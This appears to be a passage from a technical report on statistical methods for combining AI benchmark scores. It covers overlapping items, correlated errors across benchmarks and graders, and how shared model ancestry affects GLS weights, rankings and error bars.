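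The covariance between the two sampling errors is the sum of the covariances over all pairs of items, one from each benchmark, divided by n_A n_B. Only a pair that consists of the same item twice contributes anything, and it contributes v. The covariance is therefore n_s v/(n_A n_B), and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

ρ = n_s / √(n_A n_B)

The formula also holds for the difference between two models' scores, because a shared item adds the same difference to both benchmarks.

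MMStar, a benchmark for models that read images, takes 345 of its 1,500 items from MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. A public leaderboard averages scores on the two benchmarks, using a 1,000-item version of MathVista. If all 345 items are in that version, the correlation between the two benchmarks' errors is 345/√(1,500 × 1,000), or about 0.28. All 345 probably are in it, because MathVista's developers released answers for only those 1,000 of its 6,141 items, and MMStar supplies an answer for every item. If the 345 had come evenly from all 6,141, only about 56 would be in the leaderboard's version, and the correlation would be about 0.05.

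A correlation of 0.28 barely changes the best weights. With these variances and the covariance, the formula for two benchmarks gives each a weight proportional to the number of items it does not share, n_A − n_s or n_B − n_s. MMStar gets 0.64 and MathVista 0.36, compared with 0.60 and 0.40 under inverse-variance weights, which ignore the overlap. This change in weights lowers the variance of the combined score by only 0.3%. The overlap has a larger effect on the error bars. An evaluator who weighted the benchmarks equally and ignored the overlap would report a standard error 11% too small.

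An evaluator with item-level results can remove the duplicates and average the 2,155 distinct items, which gives a variance about 9% lower than reweighting the two scores with GLS. GLS does worse because it can only combine two averages that both contain the 345 shared items.

The figure of 0.28 also assumes that a model gets the same result on a shared item in both benchmarks. But the leaderboard runs each benchmark separately, and a model may answer differently the second time. If its two results on the same item correlate at 0.7, the correlation between the benchmarks' sampling errors falls to 0.20.

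Sampling is also only one source of error. For a model that answers half the items correctly, the sampling standard deviations are 1.3 points on MMStar and 1.6 on MathVista. If each score also has an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 3 points, say from a quirk in the benchmark's format, the correlation between the total errors is only 0.05.

### When one benchmark contains another

GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, comes in versions of 546, 448 and 198 questions, with each smaller version contained in the larger ones. *AI Cartography* lists 1,192 GPQA items in the data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which is the sum of the three. The data therefore appear to contain 198 questions three times and another 250 twice. An average over all 1,192 entries is only as precise as an average over about 493 different questions, so treating the entries as independent would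 make the error bar 36% too short.

If B is a random subset of A, then n_s equals n_B, and the formula gives a correlation of √(n_B/n_A). This is also the ratio of A's error standard deviation to B's, which is the threshold above which GLS gives the noisier benchmark a negative weight. At the threshold, B's weight is zero. B's score adds nothing to the estimate because A already includes all of B's questions.

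If the 448-question version of GPQA were a random subset of the 546-question version, the true correlation between their errors would be 0.906 and the smaller version would get a weight of zero. A small mistake in the correlation moves that weight away from zero. An evaluator who assumed 0.95 would give the smaller version a weight of −0.40, and one who assumed 0.85 would give it 0.18.

The weight of −0.40 is less harmful than it looks. It raises the variance by only 3.5%, because the scores on the two versions are usually close. A correct answer to any of the 448 shared questions still raises the combined score, because each question also counts through the full version. These questions count about 65% as much as the other 98. If all items are equally noisy, shared items alone can't push two benchmarks past the threshold, because n_s would have to exceed n_B. A negative weight must then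 come from another source of correlation or from an error in estimating the correlation.

Most real subsets are not random. The 198-question version of GPQA keeps questions on which experts agreed about the answer and most non-experts failed. BBH consists of 23 tasks from BIG-bench that were especially hard for models. Curation can change how noisy the items are, and GLS then gives the subset a weight proportional to

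v_A − v_B

where v_A is the average error variance of the items in the full benchmark and v_B is the average in the subset. Suppose a developer removes 500 faulty items from a benchmark of 1,000, and the error variances are 0.25 for the removed items and 0.15 for the rest. GLS gives the cleaned subset a weight of 0.25 and the full benchmark 0.75. Each clean item then counts 1.67 times as much as each faulty one, in proportion to its precision. If the developer had kept the noisier half instead, the subset's weight would be negative.

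Curation can also change what a benchmark measures. A harder subset may separate strong models that score almost the same on the full benchmark, and the additive model doesn't account for this. Giving the subset zero weight would then discard information about those models, while giving it positive weight would change the estimand.

MMStar's items were also selected, so the 345 may differ from the rest. When items have unequal variances, the overlap formula is multiplied by v_s/√(v_A v_B), where v_s is the average variance of the shared items and v_A and v_B are the averages for the two benchmarks. If a model answers 50% of the shared items correctly but 80% of each benchmark overall, the variance is 0.25 for the shared items and 0.16 for each benchmark, and the correlation rises from 0.28 to 0.44.

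### How many duplicates there are

Overlap as large as that between MMStar and MathVista seems uncommon among older text benchmarks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items in ten languages. Its developers used a text-embedding model to search for near-identical items in different benchmarks and found 285 English pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9. The count hardly changed when they required an exact match, so reworded copies were rare.

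Nearly all the pairs come from three combinations of benchmarks. About 100 are questions about the United States that appear in both MMLU and SeaEval, a test of cultural knowledge. About 100 more are word problems in both GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and ToolQA, which tests whether models can use tools to answer questions. About 80 appear in both MATH, a set of competition problems, and the mathematics part of MMLU. BenchHub gives the item counts needed to apply the overlap formula to each combination, assuming that all items have equal variance and no item appears in more than one pair.

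| Benchmarks | Shared items | Items in each benchmark | Correlation from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU and SeaEval | about 100 | 14,042 and 275 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K and ToolQA | about 100 | 1,319 and 1,545 | 0.07 |
| MATH and MMLU | about 80 | 4,521 and 14,042 | 0.01 |

More than a third of SeaEval's items are also in MMLU, but the correlation between their errors is only 0.05 because those items are less than 1% of MMLU. The correlation would be higher for a leaderboard that listed MMLU's subjects separately. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* recommends removing duplicate items before analysing a topic, which is simpler and more precise than adjusting the benchmark weights.

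These results favour diagonal weights, as far as literal copying is concerned. But benchmarks can have correlated errors without sharing a single item.

### Items that are related but not identical

*AI Cartography* tested whether items from different benchmarks remain correlated after allowing for ability. It used 87.9 million item-level results from 4,287 language models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It repeatedly drew small sets of items from all six benchmarks and fitted six statistical models of ability to each set. The simplest had a single general ability, and the preferred one added a separate ability for each benchmark. If one of these statistical models were right, its errors on any two items would be uncorrelated, which psychometricians call local independence.

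The condition failed under all six models. Overall, the models underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related. With the preferred model, observed correlations typically differed from the predicted ones by 0.11, which is above the conventional limit of 0.08 for a good fit.

The study also shuffled the items among the benchmarks and fitted the models again. For the preferred model, the typical difference rose only from 0.113 to 0.125. Once the model accounts for general ability, knowing which benchmark an item belongs to therefore adds fairly little. This fits poorly with methods that assume errors are correlated only within groups of benchmarks, because some of the remaining correlation crosses benchmark boundaries.

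Small correlations between items can become large correlations between benchmarks. Suppose that any two different items have errors correlated at r, whether they belong to the same benchmark or not. The errors of two benchmarks with n items each then correlate at

n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

With 1,000 items in each benchmark, an r of 0.001 gives a correlation of 0.50 and an r of 0.01 gives 0.91. Averaging over more items reduces their independent errors but not the error they share, so larger benchmarks can have more strongly correlated errors.

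The 0.11 can't be used as r in this formula because it measures the size of the differences regardless of sign. Positive and negative correlations partly cancel when an evaluator averages over items, and *AI Cartography* found some of both. In particular, its statistical models overestimated the relationship between IFEval, which tests whether AI models follow precise instructions, and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about short narratives. Many of the 4,287 AI models are modified copies of a few base models, which could produce some of the correlation between items. The study is good evidence that correlated errors exist on this leaderboard, but it doesn't provide a Σ that can be used directly.

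A similar mix of subjects is one likely source of shared error between benchmarks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared 15 open-weight models on BenchHub's English questions and found that 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science and art and sports. Among pairs with overall accuracies within five points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the median of each pair's average gap across subjects was 4.70 points. The test set had nearly 33,000 questions in six broad subjects, so sampling noise probably explains only a small part of these differences.

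If a model's strength in each subject departs from its general level by an independent amount with variance τ², two benchmarks have a covariance from this source of

τ² Σ_s p_As p_Bs

where p_As and p_Bs are the shares of subject s in A and B, and the sum runs over all subjects. For example, one benchmark might be half humanities and half science, and another half humanities and half technology. The parts of their errors that come from subject strengths then correlate at 0.5, even if they have no question in common. An evaluator can calculate the shares from labelled item lists, but has to estimate τ² from models' scores. Whether such a strength counts as error at all depends on the target of the index.

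### Why a score correlation of 0.96 is not an error correlation

The correlation of 0.96 that Sha and Zhao found between BBH and MMLU-Pro looks like much stronger evidence of redundancy. But it is a correlation of scores, not of errors. If the two benchmarks have equal error variances and the errors are unrelated to capability, the score correlation is

(κ² + ρ) / (κ² + 1)

where ρ is the error correlation and κ is the standard deviation of capability divided by that of the errors. If the errors are independent, a κ of 4.9 gives a score correlation of 0.96. If they correlate at 0.9, a κ of 1.2 gives the same result. GLS would weight the two benchmarks very differently alongside others in these two cases, but the figure of 0.96 is compatible with both.

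Comparing groups of models narrows the range slightly. Sha and Zhao found that the correlation varied across seven subpopulations, from 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters to 0.97 in the Qwen family. Under the formula, differences in capability can only raise a positive correlation, so the error correlation among the large models can't exceed 0.88. Their correlation may be lower just because they differ less in capability.

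Literal overlap is unlikely to explain the agreement. BenchHub contains BBH and MMLU, the benchmark that MMLU-Pro extends, but the three combinations in the table account for about 280 of BenchHub's 285 matching pairs, leaving at most about five for BBH and MMLU.

Sha and Zhao's other results show that the correlation between two benchmarks can depend heavily on which models are included. Scores on the leaderboard's mathematics benchmark and on MuSR correlate at about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a subset of 188 well-known ones. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal mostly to the mix of model sizes. But the correlation within the subset is still −0.63 after controlling for size, which suggests that selection or differences in training also matter.

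Under the additive model, scores can be negatively correlated only if the errors are negatively correlated or the selection of AI models has distorted the relationship. In either case, a covariance estimated from one set of AI models may give poor weights for another, whereas the number of shared items is the same for every AI model.

### Shared prompts, graders and software

Scores also depend on how an evaluator asks the questions and extracts the answers. The Open LLM Leaderboard runs all six benchmarks with the same test harness software. If the harness extracts one model's answers incorrectly, the errors in that model's scores can be correlated across all six benchmarks, whatever the questions are about.

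*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports how often its evaluation software failed to extract an answer from a model's response. The software instructed models to put each final answer in a box and marked a response wrong if it could not find an answer. For Gemma-3-4B-it, extraction failed on 97.99% of responses to Korean questions and 13.33% of responses to English ones. Better extraction rules reduced the Korean failure rate to 1.14%. For Olmo-3-1025-7B, another small model, they reduced it from 66.77% to 14.81%.

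The effect on the whole ranking was small. The old and new rankings of the 15 models had a rank correlation of 0.99, and most of the difference came from correcting the position of Gemma-3-4B-it. But one misread model can dominate an estimated covariance. A fault that lowered one of 15 models by 30 points on two benchmarks, and didn't affect the other models, would add 56 squared points to the covariance between those benchmarks. The 345 items shared by MMStar and MathVista add about 0.6 squared points for a model that answers half the items correctly, so an estimate of Σ from so few models would mostly reflect the fault.

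GLS can't remove a fault that affects every benchmark equally. If the fault lowers a model's score by five points on all of them, any weights that sum to one give a combined score that is five points too low. Weighting helps only when the fault affects benchmarks unequally, for instance when some use multiple-choice questions and others need an automatic grader for free-form answers.

Question format appears to affect benchmarks unequally. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, compared 32 models on 89 benchmarks. Score correlations were high between almost all benchmarks, and partly reflected whether the benchmarks shared a format, such as multiple choice or true–false, or belonged to the same family. Similarity in question wording varied much less, staying in a narrow middle range.

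To reduce the influence of format, Wu and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. For each benchmark, they searched billions of words and word fragments in ordinary text for the few whose perplexity best predicted models' scores. They then compared benchmarks by the models' perplexity on these selections. This separated benchmarks more clearly than score correlations did, and coding was the most isolated skill. However, searching billions of candidates with only 32 models can easily pick up chance relationships. In addition, the resulting similarities describe shared abilities, so they can't be used as the off-diagonal entries of Σ.

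### What to compute and what to estimate

If all items have the same variance v, an evaluator can calculate the correlation from exact duplicates using only the item lists. With item-level results, the evaluator can also replace v with the observed variances and check whether models give the same answer to both copies of an item. These calculations don't require inverting a noisy covariance matrix, but they are often unnecessary, because anyone with item-level results can count each item once. They are most useful when the item lists are public but the leaderboard publishes only total scores.

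The correlation from related subjects, formats and graders has to be estimated, and an experiment can isolate some of it. An evaluator could grade the same answers twice with different software, or run the same benchmarks with two prompts. Any change in a model's score must then come from the procedure or from random variation between runs. The covariance across models between the changes on two benchmarks estimates how much error they share through the part of the procedure that changed. The rescoring in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* was an experiment of this kind, although its purpose was to check the ranking.

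Such estimates need many models. With 15 independent models and normally distributed errors, an estimated error correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.27 if the error variances are known. Calculating the correlation of 0.28 between MMStar and MathVista doesn't require a sample of models, but that figure covers only the error from their shared items.

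## Whether shared model ancestry changes the ranking or only its uncertainty

Errors can be correlated between models as well as between benchmarks. Developers make many models by training an existing one further on new data (fine-tuning) or by averaging the parameters of several (merging). Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, studied 2,934 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that about 60% were fine-tuned or merged versions of others. If the original model misreads a type of question, its descendants may too. Whether this affects a ranking depends largely on whether any scores are missing.

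### Evidence that related models err together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Across 349 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the average rate was 42%, compared with 13% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Across 71 models on HELM, Stanford University's leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices.

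On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a shared developer raised the rate of agreement between two models' wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture raised it by 7.6, after allowing for accuracy. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models. These figures can't be used directly in Σ, because a benchmark score depends on whether an answer is wrong, not on which wrong option the model picked.

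*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between models. The study used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to infer whether each of 15 models treated a claim as true. Errors correlated at 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them with one type of probe, and at 0.42 and 0.35 with another.

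In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found no distinguishable effect of model family on how strongly errors correlate when models make rough estimates of quantities. They gave 529 estimation problems to 15 open-weight models and measured the errors in powers of ten. Errors correlated at 0.833 for pairs from the same family and 0.825 for other pairs (p = 0.36). Models of the same generation had somewhat more similar errors, with a correlation of 0.871 compared with 0.824 (p = 0.02). With only 15 models, the comparison could easily miss a modest family effect.

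All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. If every model has the same error on a benchmark, that error acts like extra difficulty. In the additive model, it becomes part of the benchmark effect and cancels out of every comparison between models. Ancestry can therefore matter only through the additional correlation among related models.

### One family, several correlations

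The correlation between relatives also depends on how an index combines their scores. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied this because developers sometimes test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta, for example, tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on one platform before a release. If 27 versions are equally good, the top score is partly luck. With normally distributed errors, luck adds about 1.5 standard errors to the top score on average when the versions correlate at 0.46, but only 0.6 when they correlate at 0.90. GLS can't remove this excess because the other versions' scores aren't in the table.

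Yang and Chen's main example is a family of five fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. When they pooled all the questions from MMLU and GSM8K, the right and wrong answers of two versions typically correlated at 0.90. A leaderboard would instead average the two benchmark accuracies with equal weights, and the sampling errors in two versions' averages correlated at only 0.46.

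The two figures differ because they weight the benchmarks differently. In an equal-weight average, a benchmark's contribution to the sampling variance is proportional to its item variance divided by its number of items. GSM8K has about a tenth as many items as MMLU, so it contributes about ten times as much variance.

| | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,319 | 14,042 |
| Share of the pooled questions | 9% | 91% |
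| Share of the average's sampling variance | 91% | 9% |
| Correlation between versions | 0.40 | 0.94 |

Weighting the two correlations by variance gives 0.91 × 0.40 + 0.09 × 0.94 = 0.45, and weighting them by the number of questions gives 0.89. Both are close to the measured values. The choice affects error bars because the variance of a difference between two equally noisy scores is proportional to one minus their correlation. A developer who used 0.90 to compare two of these versions would report an error bar less than half as long as it should be.

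Yang and Chen then resampled MMLU's 57 subjects as whole blocks, because another exam might cover different subjects. The correlation for the ranked score rose to 0.92. GSM8K's correlation was still about 0.40, so MMLU must have supplied at least about 87% of the variance in this analysis. The correlation to enter into Σ for this family therefore depends on which sources of uncertainty are included. It is 0.46 if only the choice of questions is uncertain, and 0.92 if the choice of subjects is uncertain as well.

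The correlation also depends on the type of training. Yang and Chen trained five groups of models on example answers, and the median correlation of the ranked score within each group was between 0.42 and 0.58. The median was 0.81 in a sixth group, which they trained by direct preference optimisation. This method uses pairs of better and worse answers, and it changed the model very little. In 12 families of published models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the average correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, with a median of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for models from different developers.

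Most adjacent models on that leaderboard have scores too close to separate statistically, whatever their ancestry. Yang and Chen used paired standard errors to test 394 leads between adjacent models from different developers. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and 391 leads lacked statistical support even with no allowance for private testing. Two of the other three lost support once Yang and Chen allowed for 27 private versions with correlations of at least 0.56. Their method did not apply to the third, which was still supported after a Bonferroni correction.

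### Why ancestry cancels on a complete table

Suppose that every model has a score on every benchmark, and that the error covariance factors into a model part, A, and a benchmark part, S:

Cov(e_mb, e_m′b′) = A_mm′ S_bb′

A has one row and one column per model and describes how similar the models' errors are. S does the same for benchmarks. For example, if the errors of two siblings (models with the same parent) correlate at 0.5, and the errors on two benchmarks correlate at 0.9, then one sibling's error on the first benchmark correlates with the other sibling's error on the second at 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

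Put the scores in a table Y with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The residuals are R = Y − c1′ − 1d′, where 1 is a column of ones of whatever length fits. With this covariance, GLS minimises

trace(A⁻¹ R S⁻¹ R′)

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Setting the derivative with respect to the capabilities c to zero gives A⁻¹RS⁻¹1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by A removes it:

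RS⁻¹1 = 0

Each row of this equation involves only one model, and solving it gives the earlier formula for unrelated models, ĉ_m = w′y_m − w′d̂, with weights w proportional to S⁻¹1. The ancestry correlations in A can still affect the benchmark effects d̂, but w′d̂ is the same for every model, so it cancels when two models are compared. Ancestry therefore does not change the estimated difference between any two models, however strong the correlations are.

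GLS can correct a model for errors it shares with a sibling only by using the sibling's residuals. On a complete table, each model's residuals average zero under the weights w, so the correction is also zero.

The error bars do change. The variance of an estimated difference is

Var(ĉ_m − ĉ_m′) = (A_mm + A_m′m′ − 2A_mm′) / (1′S⁻¹1)

Yang and Chen report a median correlation of 0.71 for siblings and 0.50 for models from different developers. If all the scores are equally noisy, the standard error of the difference between two siblings is about 23% smaller than that between two models from different developers. An evaluator who ignores ancestry would rank the models in the same order but would understate the evidence that one sibling is better than another.

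The result assumes that S is known. If an evaluator estimates S from the models' errors, related models provide less information than unrelated ones. For normally distributed errors with known means and equal variances, the effective number of independent models is M² divided by the sum of all the squared correlations in A, where M is the actual number of models. For example, 24 models in six families of four, with correlations of 0.5 within families and none between them, count as about 14 independent models. In the earlier example with three benchmarks, estimated GLS weights needed 24 independent observations to match equal weights, so these 24 models would not be enough.

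### When siblings are more alike on some benchmarks

The factored covariance requires two siblings to have the same error correlation on every benchmark. Yang and Chen's model families did not meet this condition. The median correlation within families was 0.44 on GSM8K but 0.83 on both TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense.

Ancestry can then change the order even on a complete table. Suppose errors on GSM8K and HellaSwag are independent of each other and have equal variances. The variance of the gap between two siblings is proportional to 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 on GSM8K and 1 − 0.83 = 0.17 on HellaSwag. GLS weights each gap by the inverse of its variance, so HellaSwag gets 77% of the weight. A model that leads its sibling by three points on GSM8K and trails by two on HellaSwag is 0.5 points ahead with equal weights but 0.8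 points behind under GLS.

Choosing benchmark weights specifically for two models with shared ancestry may give the most precise comparison between them. But a benchmark's importance would then depend on which models an evaluator compares, which would be hard to explain in a published index. If the index uses the same benchmark weights for all models, differences in error correlation affect only the error bars.

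### Missing scores

When the table is incomplete, a model's residuals no longer have to average zero over the benchmarks it shares with a sibling. Suppose siblings P and Q have errors that correlate at 0.5 on each benchmark, errors on different benchmarks are independent with equal variances, and the benchmark effects are known. P has scores on ten benchmarks, and Q has a score on only one of them. After adjustment for difficulty, P averages 60 on its ten benchmarks but scores 64 on the shared one, where Q scores 61.

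Ordinary least squares estimates a capability of 60 for P and 61 for Q, so Q leads. P's score on the shared benchmark is four points above P's estimate, so GLS predicts that Q's score there is two points too high. This lowers Q's estimate to 59, and P leads. If Q had taken all ten benchmarks, P's residuals over the shared benchmarks would cancel and Q's estimate would stay the same.

The adjustment lowers the error variance of Q's estimate by 22.5%. It would lower the variance as long as the true correlation was above 0.25, half the assumed value. Yang and Chen's median figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 between siblings after removing the part that all models share, so a rough guess of 0.5 would help in a typical family. That calculation covers only sampling error, though. If P's developer trained it for the shared benchmark after the two models diverged, GLS would lower Q's estimate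 because of an advantage that only P has.

Many score tables have far more missing scores than reported ones, so adjustments of this kind could be common. The per-model weights in *Balance of Benchmarks* depend on a model's own missing scores but not on its relatives' residuals.

When some scores are missing, the ranking also depends on the estimated benchmark effects, which in turn depend on ancestry. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero shows that, among models with complete scores, GLS weights each model in proportion to its row sum in A⁻¹. Suppose that nine models have taken benchmarks X and Y. Eight are siblings that score, on average, four points lower on Y than on X. The ninth is unrelated and scores ten points lower on Y. Ordinary least squares weights all nine equally and estimates that Y is 4.7 points harder. If the siblings' errors correlate at 0.5, GLS reduces the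 siblings' combined weight from 89% to 64% and estimates that Y is 6.2 points harder. Switching from ordinary least squares to GLS therefore raises an unrelated model that has taken only Y by 1.5 points relative to one that has taken only X.

*Extracting useful information about reversible evolutionary processes from irreversible evolutionary accumulation models* (2026) describes the same problem in biology, with one lineage that has eight living descendants and another that followed a different evolutionary pathway. Treating the descendants as independent makes the first pathway look about eight times as likely as the second, whereas accounting for ancestry gives them equal weight. In most of the study's comparisons, however, accounting for ancestry had little effect on the estimates. Ignoring it mainly made the uncertainty look too small.

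### Slopes learned from one family

Statistical models that fit S-shaped curves, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, can give results that depend on ancestry even when no scores are missing. They estimate a slope for each benchmark, and a benchmark's influence is roughly proportional to the square of its slope. If one family supplies most of the data and a benchmark's slope is twice as steep in that family as in the others, the benchmark gets up to four times the influence it would have if its slope were estimated from the other families.

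*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines MMLU results for 6,544 models, which are split very unevenly between leaderboards: 6,465 appear only on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 57 only on HELM. The Open LLM Leaderboard therefore supplies most of the information about how hard each question is and how well it separates models. The estimated abilities of the 57 HELM models depend on these question parameters, which are learned mainly from other models, many of which may be related to one another.

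Using A in the fit would reduce the influence of a large family, but it can't produce a correct common slope if the true slopes differ between families. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about studies of how training choices affect performance. Pooling families makes an estimate more precise, but the result is an average that may not hold for any particular family. Fitting separate slopes would require more models per family than most tables contain.

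### Shrinking models towards their family

Ancestry can also inform an index about capability itself. A statistical model can assume that related AI models have similar capabilities and pull each estimate towards the average of its family. Suppose a family's capabilities have mean μ and variance t², and a model's observed score y has error variance s². The estimate is

μ + t²/(t² + s²) × (y − μ)

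Shrinking each model's score toward its family's average keeps the order within a family if all the scores are equally noisy. It can reverse the order of models from different families, even when every model has a score on every benchmark, because it lowers a good score from a weak family and raises a poor score from a strong one.

In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of this kind to 13 AI models from four developers on 84 game-programming tasks. Differences between developers accounted for about 79% of the variation in ability. This share was still 76% when they removed the family level from the fit, but fell to 25% when they shuffled the family labels at random. The AI models' abilities therefore clearly cluster by developer, although this is not direct evidence that their errors are correlated.

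The public ranking uses plain pass rates, with Claude Fable 5 at 51.7% and Gemini 3 Flash at 51.6%. The three Claude models average 49.6% and the three Gemini models 51.2%. Moving each pass rate a tenth of the way towards its family's average would put Gemini 3 Flash first, with 51.56% against 51.49% for Claude Fable 5. The data don't establish either order, since both gaps are far smaller than the standard errors of nearly five points.

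Shrinkage toward the family average can make estimates more accurate on average, especially for models with few scores. But it lowers the estimate for an unusually good model from a weak family because of its relatives' results, and a developer could reasonably object to a public leaderboard doing that. Weighting by the error covariance doesn't require assuming that related models have similar capabilities.

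### Building the model part from a family tree

Biologists use family trees to fill in a matrix like A. Species that diverged recently tend to have similar traits, so a regression that treats them as independent overstates the evidence. Joseph Felsenstein proposed a solution in 1985, and Alan Grafen developed a GLS version, now known as phylogenetic least squares, in 1989.

The simplest version assumes that a trait changes by random steps along each branch of the tree, a process called Brownian motion. The covariance between two species is then proportional to the length of the path they share from the root to their last common ancestor. If P and Q share the first half of their history and R is unrelated to both, then

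A = [1, 0.5, 0; 0.5, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1]

where semicolons separate the rows.

Felsenstein's method reaches the same regression slope without inverting A. It starts with the difference between P and Q, which depends only on changes after they diverged. It then replaces the pair with an estimate of their ancestor and compares that with R. These differences, called independent contrasts, are uncorrelated because they come from separate parts of the tree. The analyst divides each contrast by its standard deviation, then fits a regression line through the origin. *The Lifetime Cardiac-Cycle Invariant in Endothermic Vertebrates* (2026) uses this method to test whether a scaling relation across species reflects more than shared evolutionary history.

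Real traits may follow the tree only partly, so biologists often multiply the off-diagonal entries of A by a number λ estimated from the data. A λ of 0 treats species as independent, and a λ of 1 keeps the full Brownian covariances. *Size and shape of terrestrial animals* (2026) estimated λ as 0.95 for body shape and 0.98 for mass in 222 species. An evaluator could estimate λ for AI models' errors in the same way, with separate values for different benchmarks if necessary.

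However, biologists usually want to estimate how two traits are related across species rather than rank the species, and that estimate depends on A. The closest equivalents in benchmarking are estimates of difficulty or of how capability grows with computing power.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, built family trees for 111 open and 45 closed language models without needing to know how developers had made them. They gave each model the openings of short texts and recorded how it continued them. By analogy with genetics, each opening is a gene and each continuation is a variant of that gene. The similarity of two models is

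S(P₁, P₂) = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where P(a|g) is how often a model gives continuation a to opening g, and each sum runs over all openings and continuations. Yax and colleagues converted the similarities to distances and used a standard algorithm from genetics to draw the trees. For five models descended from Mistral 7B, the method recovered the known tree.

Yax and colleagues also used the similarities to predict each family's benchmark scores from the other families. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.68 on average, so the similarities carry information about capability, but this result does not show how strongly errors are correlated.

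The formula gives the cosine of the angle between two lists of frequencies, so a table of these similarities is always a valid correlation matrix. An evaluator could use the table as A after multiplying its off-diagonal entries by an estimated λ, though Yax and colleagues did not do this.

Similarity between models' outputs may be a better guide to shared errors than whether the models have the same developer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts by how well they compressed together, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Pairs with less similar responses gave the same wrong answers less often on all ten groups of benchmarks, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average partial correlation was modest,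 at −0.22.

Merged models don't fit on a tree because they have several parents. A simple approximation averages the parents' covariances, so an equal merger of P and the unrelated model R would have a covariance of 0.5 with each of them and 0.25 with Q. Tamura and colleagues instead use a network that links each model to every parent. Their method represents each model by a list of numbers and penalises differences between linked models during fitting. This brings related models' predicted abilities closer together, much as shrinkage towards a family mean does.

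Tamura and colleagues used the network to predict the performance of models with few test results, and judged the predictions mainly by whether they preserved the models' order. Among models derived from Qwen2.5-7B, predicted and actual performance correlated at 0.72, compared with 0.46 for a method based on model characteristics such as size and type. Across all kinds of models, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.26. Ancestry may not explain the whole improvement, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

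This is close to ranking by ancestry, but it models similarities in ability and has no error covariance matrix. Nobody appears to have ranked AI models by phylogenetic least squares. The Open LLM Leaderboard would allow a direct test, because it has complete scores on six benchmarks and records the parents of many models. A researcher could hide most of the scores of some fine-tuned models, estimate their capabilities with and without A, and compare both rankings with the one from the complete table.

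## Whether variation shared by benchmarks is error or ability

Scores on related benchmarks, like scores of related models, may vary together because of real ability as well as shared error. If the models that do unusually well on one coding benchmark also do unusually well on another, they may just be good at coding. Σ should contain only error, so an evaluator has to decide how much of this agreement to count as error before GLS can set any weights, and the scores alone are not enough to decide it.

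### One set of correlations, two readings

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks in a set where every pair had at least five models in common. It sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them.

Suppose, as a rough approximation, that these medians are ordinary correlations between scores with a variance of 1. General capability then accounts for 0.68 of the variance, something that benchmarks in a category share accounts for 0.11, and the remaining 0.21 is specific to each benchmark. The score covariance matrix is

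S = 0.68 · 11′ + 0.11 · K + 0.21 · I

where I is the identity matrix, and K has a 1 wherever two benchmarks belong to the same category (including the diagonal) and zeros elsewhere.

Someone measuring general capability would count the middle term as error, so the errors on two coding benchmarks would correlate at 0.11/0.32, or 0.34. In an index with two coding benchmarks and one mathematics benchmark, GLS would then give each coding benchmark a weight of 0.30 and the mathematics benchmark 0.40. Someone measuring coding would count the middle term as ability. The coding benchmarks would then have independent errors and each get half the weight, while the mathematics benchmark would get none, because its expected score reflects a different ability. S is the same in both cases, so data on more models would not show which set of weights is right.

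The choice also affects the error bars. The average of the two coding scores has an error variance of 0.105 as a measure of coding and 0.215 as a measure of general capability, so its error bar is 43% longer in the second case.

The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is uncertain. Epoch AI warns that the correlations rest on few models and depend heavily on when those models came out. METR's Time Horizons benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. These differences in release dates could account for some of the gap.

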